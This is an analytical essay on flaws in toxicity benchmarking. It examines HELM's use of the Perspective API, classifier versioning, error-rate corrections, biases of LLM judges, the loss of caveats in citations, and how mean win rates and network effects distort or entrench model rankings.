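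Updating a classifier can make it more valid, but the new scores are then not directly comparable with the old ones. Freezing it keeps the scoring method the same while the language being scored changes. Either choice can create a false trend. Model B from the earlier example has a true rate of 2% and a measured rate of 3.56%. If the classifier's makers halve the false alarms, the measured rate drops to 2.58%. If they freeze the classifier and new slurs lower its sensitivity from 80% to 60%, the measured rate drops to 3.16%. In both cases a reader would think that models had become less toxic, although the true rate was still 2%.

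A frozen classifier keeps the procedure constant but doesn't guarantee that scores mean the same thing over time. Newer models learn from newer text, and a classifier from 2020 may miss more of what they write than it missed in 2020. The error would then depend on the age of the model, so it wouldn't cancel out when comparing older and newer models.

Freezing a classifier still has one clear advantage over silently updating it, because researchers can test the frozen version on newly labelled texts and see how much less accurate it has become. Once a provider has overwritten the old version, researchers can measure the effect of the change only on texts that someone had already scored.

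Freezing the classifier might have done little harm to an English-language suite that lasts a few years. On English comments from Jigsaw's traffic, Lees and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.977 and the older API had 0.974. The two versions ranked texts in almost the same order. But a classifier's scores can fall while the order stays nearly the same, and a benchmark that counts every text scoring above 0.5 will record the lower scores as a fall in toxicity. Jigsaw launched the new model for ten other languages in December 2021 and planned to move the existing languages to it later, so it may or may not explain the changes that Pozzobon and colleagues found in English.

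A benchmark can also change a flawed metric and still compare results over time. If the metric's provider keeps the old version available after releasing a new one, researchers can run both on the same texts. American school-testing programmes have long had to change their tests while preserving trends. They use linking methods to estimate how scores on one test translate into scores on another.

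### A flawed metric or a badly versioned one

Much of the case is an argument against unversioned tools rather than flawed metrics, because the rescoring results don't show that the API measured toxicity badly. Scores would also stop being comparable if a perfect classifier replaced a poor one without notice, while a crude list of swear words would keep them comparable as long as the list never changed. Versioning is not hard. *Bye Bye Perspective API* points to EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program for testing language models, in which every test has a version number that contributors raise when they make a breaking change.

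The results seriously weaken the defence that keeping the API preserved comparison over time. *Bye Bye Perspective API* describes how the tool's wide use made studies comparable, which encouraged more researchers to use it, but also reports that unannounced retraining made results from different times incomparable. Researchers who stayed with the API for continuity were using the same name and web address, but the classifier had changed. They would therefore have lost less comparability by switching than they thought.

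More generally, the better known a metric's flaws are, the more reason an outside company that maintains it has to fix them. Every fix changes the scores. HELM treated the well-documented limitations of Jigsaw's metric as reassuring, but they also gave Jigsaw reason to change it. Benchmark maintainers can rely on a flawed metric to stay the same only if they control its version.

HELM can still largely serve its main purpose, comparing models under the same conditions, despite these problems. Pozzobon and colleagues could make all 37 models comparable again by rescoring their outputs together, because those outputs had been published with HELM. Any classifier would have worked for this. Once the API closes, researchers will still be able to rescore those outputs with another classifier, but they won't be able to add a new model to the old toxicity ranking.

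## Whether a known and stated flaw is better than an untested replacement

Liang and colleagues chose the Perspective API for HELM because, they argued, other researchers had tested it thoroughly, whereas newer detectors might be better but had little evidence behind them. This argument supports keeping the API only if a score with understood errors is safer to interpret than one with unknown errors.

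People often prefer a known flaw to an untested replacement, and they are right to. A pilot, for example, may prefer an altimeter that reads 50 feet too high to a new one nobody has tested, because she can subtract the 50 feet. But this works only if someone has measured the error, it is the same on today's flight, and she remembers to subtract it.

### Knowledge from the wrong texts

By 2022 researchers had documented many of the API's errors, but much of the evidence came from human-written tweets and website comments. Gehman, Welbl, Si and their colleagues made only small checks on machine-written text. In the check by Si and colleagues, the API flagged a remark that something "just makes you look silly" but missed one about not knowing any successful black people.

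These studies show what kinds of mistakes the API makes, but they don't give its error rates for the 30 models in HELM, which a reader would need to adjust HELM's scores.

### Turning an error rate into a correction

If the error rates are known, the adjustment is easy. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by rearranging the formula that links a model's measured rate *m* to its true rate *t*:

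*t* = (*m* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1),

where *Se* is the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. Take a model with a measured rate of 3.56% and a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The true rate is 0.0156 / 0.78, or 2%.

The same correction fails on HELM when it uses the error rates from Si and colleagues' chatbot sentences, a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of about 95%. It turns the highest toxicity that HELM measured on non-toxic prompts, 3.4%, into −2.7%, which is impossible. The API must have falsely flagged a smaller share of that model's text than of the chatbot sentences, so the published error rates can't be used to correct HELM.

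The correction also magnifies mistakes in the error rates, because it divides by *Se* + *Sp* − 1. Fiedler warns that the correction becomes unstable when this number is small. With the chatbot error rates, a mistake of one percentage point in the specificity moves the corrected rate by about 1.7 points.

Even rough error rates can be used to put bounds on a model's true rate. Suppose two models have measured rates of 2.78% and 3.56%, the sensitivity is 80% for both, and the specificity for each is somewhere between 97.5% and 98.5%. The first model's true rate is then between 0.4% and 1.6%, and the second's is between 1.4% and 2.6%. These ranges overlap, so they don't establish the ranking. The ranking would be established if the specificity for each model were known to be within 0.2 points of 98%, but that precision would take nearly 19,000 human-labelled harmless texts per model.

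Human labeling can take less work. If each model wrote 10,000 texts, people could read only the 634 that the classifier flagged. They would confirm 80 as toxic for the first model and 160 for the second. The ratio between the two models' toxicity rates would be right as long as the classifier misses the same share of toxic text from both.

Another method, also described by Fiedler, starts from the human labels and uses the classifier only to adjust the rate they give. Suppose people label a random 1,000 of a model's texts and find 2.1% toxic. The classifier flags 3.9% of those texts but 3.56% of the others, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly more toxic than the rest. In its simplest form, the method subtracts this difference of 0.34 percentage points from 2.1% and estimates a true rate of 1.76%.

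The method doesn't require anyone to know the classifier's errors in advance, which weakens the case for a well-studied classifier. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. With a random sample of human labels for each model, HELM could have used an untested detector as safely as the API.

### An argument that always favours the incumbent

Researchers study the tools that other researchers use, so a popular classifier attracts critiques. Under HELM's argument, those critiques become a reason to keep using it. A new classifier has been studied less, partly because the big suites don't use it. Taken literally, the argument means that no discovery of a flaw could ever count against the API, since every discovery makes its limits better known.

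A defender of the old tool can reply that replacing it is risky, because a known false alarm rate of 2% may be better than one that could be anywhere from 0.5% to 10%. That is a good reason to hesitate, but only until someone tests the replacement. On 1,000 harmless texts, a classifier with a rate of 0.5% would flag about five and one with a rate of 10% would flag about 100, so a modest test would settle the question.

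HELM made this possible by publishing the models' text for others to rescore, so keeping the API can be read as a provisional choice. But the paper doesn't state what result would have led to a switch.

### What thermometers suggest about flawed standards

The philosopher Hasok Chang offers a better defence of starting with a flawed standard. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), he asks how anyone could have shown that a thermometer was accurate before there were accurate thermometers. To check that mercury expands evenly with temperature, an experimenter must already know the temperature.

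Chang answers that scientists began with standards they knew were imperfect and used them to build better ones, which then corrected the originals. He calls this epistemic iteration. For example, people first judged heat by touch. They accepted early instruments because these mostly agreed with touch, and later trusted the instruments when the two disagreed. This process didn't require a perfect starting point, so the API's flaws alone aren't a sufficient objection to HELM.

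Chang's history gives less support to keeping the API on the grounds that it is familiar. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested types of thermometer by checking whether instruments of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass did not agree well enough at high temperatures. Air thermometers did, even when the air's density varied. This comparison led Regnault to prefer air thermometers for precise work, even though mercury thermometers were more familiar.

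A flawed metric is worth keeping in a benchmark when it helps to produce a better one. For that to happen, benchmark designers have to score the same texts with both metrics for a time and be willing to trust the new metric over the old when they disagree. HELM made this overlap possible by publishing its text. Stanford's later suites measured other things instead, and Suau and colleagues chose the replacement that agreed most with the API rather than one they might trust over it.

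Measures of toxicity may also be harder to improve in this way than measures of temperature. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that temperature scales are anchored to physical reference points such as the freezing point of water. Only 38% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Without some anchor, nobody can tell which metric is right when a new one disagrees with an old one.

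### The record of language models as judges

The likeliest replacement for a toxicity classifier is now a language model that reads a text and rates it. On accuracy, such judges appear to have overtaken the older tools. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared many judges with human ratings and found that most toxicity judges were off by more than half a point on a typical sentence. But the classifiers did worse overall. The Perspective API rated toxicity 0.82 points too low on average, and the open classifier Detoxify rated it 1.03 points too low. (An error above 1 can't occur on a scale from 0 to 1, so the researchers must have converted the classifiers' scores. Some of the gap may come from treating a probability that readers object as a degree of toxicity.)

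*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), which tested ways to rewrite toxic text politely in nine languages, supports the same conclusion. Chinese was the only language in which a purpose-built toxicity classifier matched human judgements better than every language model judge did.

The judges have their own faults. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked eight answers to medical questions, including their own. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average, including judges whose answers were among the worst. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were often small but could change rankings because the models' scores were close.

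Self-preference doesn't appear in every benchmark. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, tested for it and found no strong pattern. So a suite's maintainers can't assume that their judge favours models from its own family, or that it doesn't.

A judge can also be consistent and still miss changes that matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, edited scientific claims and asked seven judges whether each one went beyond its evidence. The judges kept the same verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit changed only the wording. But they changed their verdict on only 31.9% of the edits that affected whether the claim was justified, such as turning "may improve" into "substantially and consistently improves". They were especially poor at detecting that a claim had become more confident. A toxicity judge with the same weakness might miss the change from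 a complaint to a threat, although nobody has shown that it would.

Researchers usually validate LLM judges by checking that their ratings correlate with human ones. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human ratings are often inconsistent and the judges may be doing a different task. For one popular set of summaries, people rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later studies had judges rate one summary or a pair at a time, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and some changed the definition of fluency.

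The weaknesses of LLM judges now have a large literature, which *LLJ Cards* (2026) surveys before recommending how researchers should document their use of judges. Judges as a group therefore meet HELM's criterion of being closely studied, so the argument that favoured the API in 2022 no longer favours it over judges, its main rival. A particular judge may still be untested. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* found that changing a judge's design could change which models ranked highest, so a study of a judge with one model and prompt provides little evidence about a judge with a different model or prompt. Studies of the API likewise provided little evidence about the new version whenever Jigsaw retrained it.

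### What a disclaimer covers

Another common defence is that the paper disclosed the flaw. HELM plainly did, and disclosure is better than silence because it lets other researchers look for the problem. Whether disclosure makes it acceptable to use the metric depends on what the paper then claims.

If model A scored lower than model B on a toxicity classifier, the statement that it did so is true whatever the classifier's faults. A disclaimer about those faults is enough for that statement, but it doesn't support the conclusion that model A is less toxic. A leaderboard that ranks models under the heading "Toxicity" implies that conclusion. HELM's summary of its findings also makes a claim about toxicity itself rather than classifier scores, describing the toxicity of the models' text as low on average and largely constant across models.

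Authors could make only the first claim, but then few people would care about the result. Readers want to know which model is less likely to insult someone, and they look at a classifier's output only because they think it measures that.

Yu and colleagues found that 94% of the safety benchmarks in their review acknowledged some uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer, but only 34% specified the risks they left uncovered. They contrast these disclaimers, which leave the benchmark unchanged, with engineering, where uncertainty leads to a safety margin. For example, an engineer who is unsure how strong a beam is makes it thicker.

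If deleting the caveat about a flawed metric from a paper would not require changing any conclusion, threshold or ranking, the caveat had no effect on the research.

### Four papers that used the same classifier

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, come closest to passing. They retrained versions of GPT-3 on 80 carefully written answers to fit its behaviour to a chosen set of values. The API gave the retrained models lower toxicity scores, but Solaiman and Dennison noted that the API tends to flag words for social groups and African-American English, and gave this as their reason for running further evaluations. Three people, who did not know which model had written each answer, rated it from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the intended values. The retrained models also received higher ratings.

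They also looked at which words the models most often associated with different groups, and these results were more mixed. Some of the smaller retrained models still associated Muslims with terrorism, which the average toxicity scores did not reveal. The human ratings were also limited, because raters judged fit with the chosen values, not toxicity. The ratings supported the claim that the models had improved but did not show how often the API was wrong.

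Si and colleagues went further in measuring the API's errors but did less with the results. Their main finding was that about 8% of two chatbots' replies to posts from the forum 4chan were toxic. Correcting the two measured rates, 8.4% and 7.0%, with the error rates from their own labelled sample would give roughly 5.7% and 3.4%. The same correction would give negative rates for replies to Reddit comments, so the API's error rates evidently differ between the two sites. Si and colleagues reported the uncorrected figures and concluded that the API was "accurate enough" for their purposes.

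They also ran a second classifier, which had higher precision than the API but caught far fewer toxic sentences. They wrote that this made their results more robust. The table shows the share of replies that each classifier flagged when they tried to provoke three chatbots with harmless-looking questions, some of which had openings that had worked well before. (The API's figures leave out replies to questions that it rated toxic.)

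| Chatbot | Ordinary questions, API | Ordinary questions, second classifier | Chosen openings, API | Chosen openings, second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, medium | 3.27% | 2.90% | 3.97% | 3.47% |
| BlenderBot, large | 6.67% | 5.80% | 9.90% | 8.63% |
| DialoGPT | 8.27% | 3.70% | 10.70% | 3.27% |

Both classifiers rated the large BlenderBot as more toxic than the medium one, so that comparison looks sound. But the API ranked DialoGPT as the most toxic of the three, while the second classifier put it well below the large BlenderBot and, for questions with chosen openings, slightly below the medium one. Si and colleagues still concluded that DialoGPT was more vulnerable than the medium BlenderBot, and suggested that its Reddit training data was the cause. They did not qualify that conclusion, although the second classifier's results gave them reason to.

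Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, treated the API's accuracy as settled and justified relying on it by citing its AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 (the chance that it scores a toxic text higher than a harmless one). They concluded that the API was unbiased because its AUC was between 0.96 and 1.0 for sentences mentioning different social groups.

A classifier can have the same AUC for two groups and still wrongly flag harmless sentences about one of them more often. Suppose it gives every harmless sentence about one group a score of 0.6 and every toxic one 0.9, while for another group the scores are 0.1 and 0.8. The AUC is a perfect 1.0 for each group, but at the threshold of 0.5 that Park and Rudzicz used, the classifier flags every harmless sentence about the first group and none about the second.

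Park and Rudzicz used the API both to choose training texts and to grade the results. They reported that their best method cut GPT-2's toxicity on difficult prompts from 38.9% to 5.75%. A fall that large is probably real in part, but it is unknown how much of it a human reader would notice. Park and Rudzicz cited the DeepMind study by Welbl and colleagues, which had shown the year before why this matters.

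Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts*, studied how people on Twitter and Reddit discuss false information. Their methods section has one sentence on the limitations and possible biases of the API they used. They reported that toxicity around the 2016 US election was about 0.30 on Reddit and 0.15 on Twitter, and attributed differences of this kind partly to how the two platforms work.

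The caveat didn't affect how they made the comparison. They scored each user on all of that user's posts joined into one text, so active users and users of the wordier platform had longer texts. Longer texts have more chances to include something offensive. They also found that toxicity rose with the variety of words in a user's text, and variety tends to increase with length. The platforms may really differ, but comparing texts of equal length would have been one way to account for the API's limitations.

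### What happens to a caveat when others cite the result

Even a caveat central to the original paper can get lost when others cite it. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) describes how this happened to a short 1980 letter to a medical journal, which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients given opioids. By 2017 more than 600 publications had cited the letter, and fewer than 20% of them mentioned that the patients were in hospital. Many used it as evidence that opioid prescriptions in general were safe.

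That case is extreme. They also cite a check of 3,347 claims in leading psychology journals, which found most citations acceptable, though about 19% left out crucial nuances or misrepresented the original. Their own study used a program to compare about 13 million citing sentences with the findings they cited, and rated how closely each pair matched from 1 to 5. Most pairs scored around 3.5. Scores were only 0.06 lower when the citing paper also cited another paper that had already described the original. The program measured overall similarity, so the study can't show how often caveats disappear.

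Citations were also less faithful when they crossed from one field to another. This is a concern for toxicity scores because social scientists borrow the Perspective API from computer science and may not know the criticisms of it. Nobody appears to have traced what happens to caveats about the API itself. A suite can reduce the risk by putting the caveat in the name of the score, since that is what people copy. A column headed "Share of answers flagged by Perspective API, April 2023" would be harder to mistake for a measurement of toxicity.

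## How one flawed metric affects a suite's rankings

A suite could be useful even if none of its scores were right, as long as it put the models in the right order. Someone choosing between two models mainly needs to know which is better, and a test that scores both too low can still show that. On this view, a caveat about the size of the scores matters little to readers.

Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) makes the fullest case for this view, which Hardt summarised in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Hardt accepts the usual complaints that benchmarks invite gaming, carry biases and give a skewed picture of what models can do, but argues that they have also driven progress. Hardt's explanation is that model rankings often carry over from one dataset to another, while accuracy figures don't, even when the datasets are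 similar. Hardt therefore calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

### Accuracy that fell and an order that held

The main evidence comes from image classification, in which a program names the object in a picture. The leading test of the 2010s was ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photos from the same website and period, and paid crowdworkers to confirm what each one showed. Then they ran existing models on 10,000 of the new photos.

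Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking hardly changed. AlexNet, the 2012 model that began the deep learning era on ImageNet, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place. The top model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and slipped to third, while the fourth-place model, which had been only 0.4 points behind it, rose to first.

Recht and colleagues also showed that scores mean little on their own. They made three versions of the new test set from one pool of correctly labelled photos, varying only how many crowdworkers had matched each photo to its category. Average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the easiest and hardest versions, roughly the whole range among the models that came after AlexNet. In all three versions, a model's accuracy on the original test set still predicted its accuracy on the new one well.

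They offered a simple model of how this could happen. Each classifier *j* has a skill *s*ⱼ, each picture has a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between the two. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the classifier's accuracy is

Φ((*s*ⱼ − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. A harder test has a larger *μ*, which lowers every accuracy, but the classifier with more skill still scores higher. Recht and colleagues did not present this as the true explanation. It does make one assumption plain, which is that a picture that is hard for one classifier is hard for all of them.

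Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a much bigger change in *ImageNot*, building a new dataset with 1,000 different categories. A program chose the pictures from the web by their captions, and nobody checked the labels. They then trained nine well-known model designs on it from scratch. The best reached about 60% accuracy, compared with about 85% on ImageNet, yet all nine ranked in the same order on both datasets. Their improvements over AlexNet on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99. Salaudeen and Hardt concluded that a benchmark may not need clean labels to track progress.

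### From labelled pictures to toxic text

That conclusion concerns accuracy on answers that a person or program labelled in advance, so it may not apply to a suite with an error-prone toxicity classifier. If a photo of a cat is labelled "kettle", every model that recognises the cat loses the point. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, a model that is right 85% of the time scores about 60%, and one that is right 75% of the time scores about 53%, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same.

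A toxicity classifier labels the text each model writes, and that text differs between models, so unlike on ImageNet, the models aren't all scored against the same wrong labels. Experiments with ImageNet therefore can't show whether the classifier makes mistakes equally often for each model, which is the question of measurement invariance.

The models in these experiments also had widely spread scores. The nine designs that Salaudeen and Hardt compared ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet, whereas every model in HELM had a measured toxicity of 3.4% or less on non-toxic prompts. Even for image models, the ranking was less certain when scores were close. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset, Salaudeen and Hardt found that the margins of error overlapped for most of the best models.

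Hardt acknowledges a further problem with ranking language models, which is that a worse model may win because its training on huge amounts of web text happened to prepare it better for the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. This would not work for toxicity, where some developers have prepared their models by filtering the training data with the Perspective API. Giving every model extra training on filtered text would change the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

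HELM's results suggest that language models are harder to rank than image classifiers. Liang and colleagues tested Meta's OPT on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. OPT scored 79.1%, making it one of the most accurate models, when they presented each possible answer separately, but 30.2%, close to guessing, when they listed the answers together. The best format also differed from model to model, so using one format for all of them favours some.

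Some decisions also require more than a ranking. A company deciding whether to release a model to the public needs to know how often the model will insult people. If all the models insult people too often, the least toxic one is still a bad choice. Salaudeen and Hardt warned against extending their findings to benchmarks that people read as measurements of what a model can do.

The rankings defence gives HELM's toxicity metric only limited support, because the defence provides no reason to trust the order of models with close scores.

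### How a third model can decide between two others

Hardt also says the stability of rankings does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks. Such a benchmark has to combine the rankings from each task into one, and the method it uses can spread an error in one task's results to comparisons that seem unrelated.

A common method is the mean win rate. In each column of results, a model's win rate is the share of the other models that it beats. Its mean win rate is the average over the columns. With *m* models and *n* columns, the mean win rate of model *i* is

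*W*ᵢ = (1/*n*) × Σₖ (number of models that *i* beats in column *k*) / (*m* − 1).

HELM calculated this separately for each metric, with the scenarios as columns, and did not combine accuracy and toxicity into one ranking. A suite that combined them could have the following problem.

Suppose that model A is more accurate than model B, and B is less toxic than A. Each wins one column, so they tie. The table shows what happens when the suite adds a third model, C. (The orders run from best to worst.)

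| Models in the suite | Order on accuracy | Order on toxicity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, B | B, A | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| With C second on accuracy, last on toxicity | A, C, B | B, A, C | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| With C last on accuracy, second on toxicity | A, B, C | B, C, A | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

C determines whether A or B comes first, even though A and B behave identically in all three rows and C loses overall both times it is included.

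A wrong toxicity score can have the same effect. In the second row, A leads B by 0.75 to 0.50. If the classifier underrates C's toxicity and ranks C ahead of A, the order on toxicity becomes B, C, A, and all three models tie at 0.50. A loses its lead over B because of an error in C's score, even though the classifier scored A and B correctly.

This is not a quirk of the mean win rate. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compared a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. They then applied a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950. It covers any method that combines rankings alone and has to work for every possible set of rankings of three or more models on three or more tasks. No such method can meet all of these conditions:

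- No single task always decides the result.
- If every task puts one model above another, so does the final ranking.
- The final order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

The mean win rate meets the first two and fails the third.

Zhang and Hardt tested this on 11 rankings that use win rates, including HELM's rankings for accuracy, fairness and robustness, which covered 67 models. For each ranking, they started with the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker models whose addition would most disturb the order of those leaders. In more than half of the rankings, they could move at least one leading model by half the length of the list or more. These are worst cases, and an ordinary new model would usually cause less disruption. But suites keep adding models, and nobody chooses them to keep the ranking stable.

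### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt suspected that a benchmark becomes less stable as its tasks become more diverse. They measured diversity by how much the models' rankings differ from task to task, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for rankings that look random.

Some benchmarks average scores instead of win rates, so adding a model can't change the order of the others. For seven of these, Zhang and Hardt made a different irrelevant change. They adjusted a task's scores to simulate replacing some of its correct answers with random ones. This keeps the models in the same order on that task but narrows the gaps between their scores, so the task counts for less in the average. They then searched for the combination of such changes that altered the overall ranking most.

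More diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 or 0.77 for benchmarks that average scores, and 0.61 or 0.50 for those that use win rates, depending on how movement in the ranking was measured. The comparison included two artificial extremes, a benchmark with one task copied 100 times and another with 100 random tasks, which probably strengthen the correlation. The search could also replace up to 99% of a task's answers. But even when at least half of each task's answers were left intact, one model could move 45% of the way through the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models.

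Toxicity makes a suite more diverse. In HELM, accuracy, robustness and fairness rose and fell together, while toxicity had an average correlation near zero with the other metrics. If a suite merged these four metrics into one ranking, toxicity scores would often determine the order of models that are close on the other three. An invalid toxicity metric would therefore distort the ranking more than an invalid version of any of the others, though a valid one would also add the most new information.

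Zhang and Hardt's tests can't show how large that damage would be in HELM. The tests excluded metrics with many missing values or with scores that barely differed between models, because frequent ties make win rates hard to calculate. That left only accuracy, fairness and robustness among HELM's quality and harm metrics.

### Ranking models that barely differ

A win rate records which model scored better but not by how much. A lead of 40 percentage points in accuracy counts as one win, and so does having one fewer text in a thousand flagged as toxic. This matters little when the models' scores are well spread out, but HELM found that toxicity rates were nearly constant and close to zero in almost every core scenario.

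Suppose that 30 models are equally toxic and that the classifier flags an average of two in every 1,000 of their texts. If each model writes 1,000 texts, about four models will have no flagged texts by chance alone, and about as many will have at least four. A model with one flagged text will beat about 59% of the others. If the classifier wrongly flags two more of its texts, the model will beat only about 14%. Those two errors raise its measured toxicity by 0.2 percentage points and move it from the upper half of the ranking to near the bottom.

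HELM nevertheless ranked the models on toxicity by their head-to-head results across the core scenarios. Every scenario counted equally, so nearly all of the toxicity ranking came from scenarios in which the models hardly differed. T0++, a model with 11 billion parameters, ranked as the most toxic of the 30. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because averaging over a dozen scenarios removes much of the luck. But averaging does not remove a classifier's consistent tendency to flag one model's style more than another's. Ranking models on small differences also helps to explain why small changes in score moved them so many places when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored HELM's toxicity test.

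When models bunch together near perfect accuracy, researchers regard the test as essentially solved. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits once widely used to test new methods, on which the best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy. A toxicity test on which every model scores close to zero likewise leaves little room for improvement.

HELM's accuracy ranking contains a milder case. Two of its 16 scenarios ask for summaries of news articles, and HELM reported that the automated scores for these summaries largely missed observed differences in quality. The two scenarios still make up an eighth of each model's win rate for accuracy, so they could shift it by up to 12.5 percentage points. That would not have threatened the leader, which won over 90% of its comparisons. It could matter in the middle of the table, where HELM treated a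 win rate above 55% as clearly better than chance.

Averaging the scores themselves avoids this magnification. At least one newer Stanford leaderboard, *HELM Arabic* (2025), reports a mean score for each model. But an average can have the opposite fault, giving too little weight to a column whose scores vary less than the others. Suppose a suite averages accuracy with the share of texts that are not toxic. A model with 63% accuracy and 4% toxicity gets 79.5, and one with 59% accuracy and 1% toxicity gets 79.0. The first model ranks higher even though it produces toxic text four times as often, because its four-point lead in accuracy outweighs its three-point deficit in toxicity.

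A flawed metric can distort an average more when its scores vary widely. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) warns that when scores are averaged, a bad result on any one task may set a model up for failure. On HELM's toxic prompts, for instance, measured toxicity reached 15.7%, enough to cancel a large lead in accuracy.

Other ways of combining results may be more robust than taking the mean. *Vote'n'Rank* (2023) reports that this is true of several methods it borrows from voting theory. It can also work out the conditions under which a given model would win, which would help readers of a suite with a doubtful metric see whether a model's first place depends on the toxicity column. But none of these methods can correct the column itself. If the classifier puts two models in the wrong order, a better voting rule will still count that wrong order.

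### A weak number or an empty column

A suite can keep a flawed metric out of its rankings by leaving its column empty, but this would continue the neglect of harms that HELM was meant to end. "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models", the paper that introduced HELM, says that benchmarks "encode values and priorities". If the big suites report only accuracy, developers have less reason to work on anything else.

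Measuring several harms on the same texts can also reveal conflicts between them. In some HELM scenarios, models with less gender bias tended to be more toxic. Liang and colleagues concluded that efforts to reduce one harm might make another worse, and that measuring only one may not be enough. This is a good reason to report several metrics, but the finding depends on both metrics being accurate. HELM measures gender bias by how evenly a model mentions men and women. If the toxicity classifier gives text higher toxicity scores just for containing words for women, a model that mentions women more often could score as less biased and more toxic even if it insults no one.

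Critics worry that people will take reassurance from a weak metric when they should investigate further. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the 210 safety benchmarks in their review tested only for risks their makers had defined in advance, and warned that this can create unwarranted confidence. They also found that 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates, which count a mild insult and a credible threat as one failure each. They point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

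A failure rate is also a poor measure of harm without an estimate of how often users will trigger the failure. Suppose two products use models with the same benchmark score, each writing something toxic in response to 10% of provocative prompts. If provocative prompts make up one in 100 messages to the first product and one in 1,000 to the second, the first will produce ten times as many toxic replies per message.

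An older criticism of safety benchmarks is that their scores often rise with general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found this pattern in many safety benchmarks, which means a developer could present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety. The criticism does not apply to HELM's toxicity metric, which had almost no correlation with accuracy. But random numbers would also have almost no correlation with accuracy, so this result is not evidence that the metric measures toxicity.

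*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives a reason to prefer flawed measures to none. Even if every mathematics benchmark has problems, combining many of them can give a better estimate of mathematical ability than using any one alone, because separate errors tend to average out. However, Kearns also found that a standard method for extracting abilities from many scores often recovers model size instead. Kearns's own method accounts for model size and measurement error, and it predicted results on unseen tests better than the leading alternative.

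The argument supports HELM's toxicity column much less than it would support one based on several classifiers with different weaknesses. The same classifier filled all 12 cells in HELM's column, so it could make the same kinds of mistake in each.

Neither side has shown how readers or developers respond to a weak toxicity score, so both are guessing. A suite can still address the worry about neglect by publishing the share of flagged texts, with margins of error, next to accuracy. To avoid false assurance, it can decline to make claims about how safe the models are from those results, or to rank the models on them, since the metric can't tell the models apart.

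In a combined ranking, leaving a column empty is safer than filling it with a flawed metric. A flawed toxicity metric can change which of two models comes first overall, and a reader who sees only the final order cannot tell. HELM avoided that danger by reporting each metric separately. It would have lost little by also leaving out the toxicity ranking, since readers could still have compared models by their toxicity rates.

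## Why researchers keep measures they know to be flawed

Researchers often use a flawed metric because other researchers use it. This can be a sensible choice for each of them even when they would all be better off with a different metric.

### A switch that nobody wants to make first

Suppose researchers choose between an old measure, worth 2 to each user on its own merits, and a new one, worth 5. A score is more useful when there are more scores to compare it with, so each user also gains 6 times the share of other users who chose the same measure. If *x* is the share of others who use the new measure, the old one is worth 2 + 6(1 − *x*) and the new one 5 + 6*x*.

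| Share of others using the new measure | Value of staying with the old | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 5 |
| 10% | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| 25% | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 100% | 2 | 11 |

A researcher who switches measures alone gets 5 instead of 8, but if everyone switches, each gets 11. Switching becomes the better choice once more than a quarter of the others have switched, and each further switch makes it more attractive. Below a quarter, those who have switched would do better to go back.

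Economists call this kind of benefit from other people's use a network effect. It keeps the researchers on the old measure only because they value comparison more than the new measure's quality advantage of 3. If they gained 2 times the share of others using the same measure, instead of 6 times, a researcher who switched alone would get 5, more than the 4 from staying.

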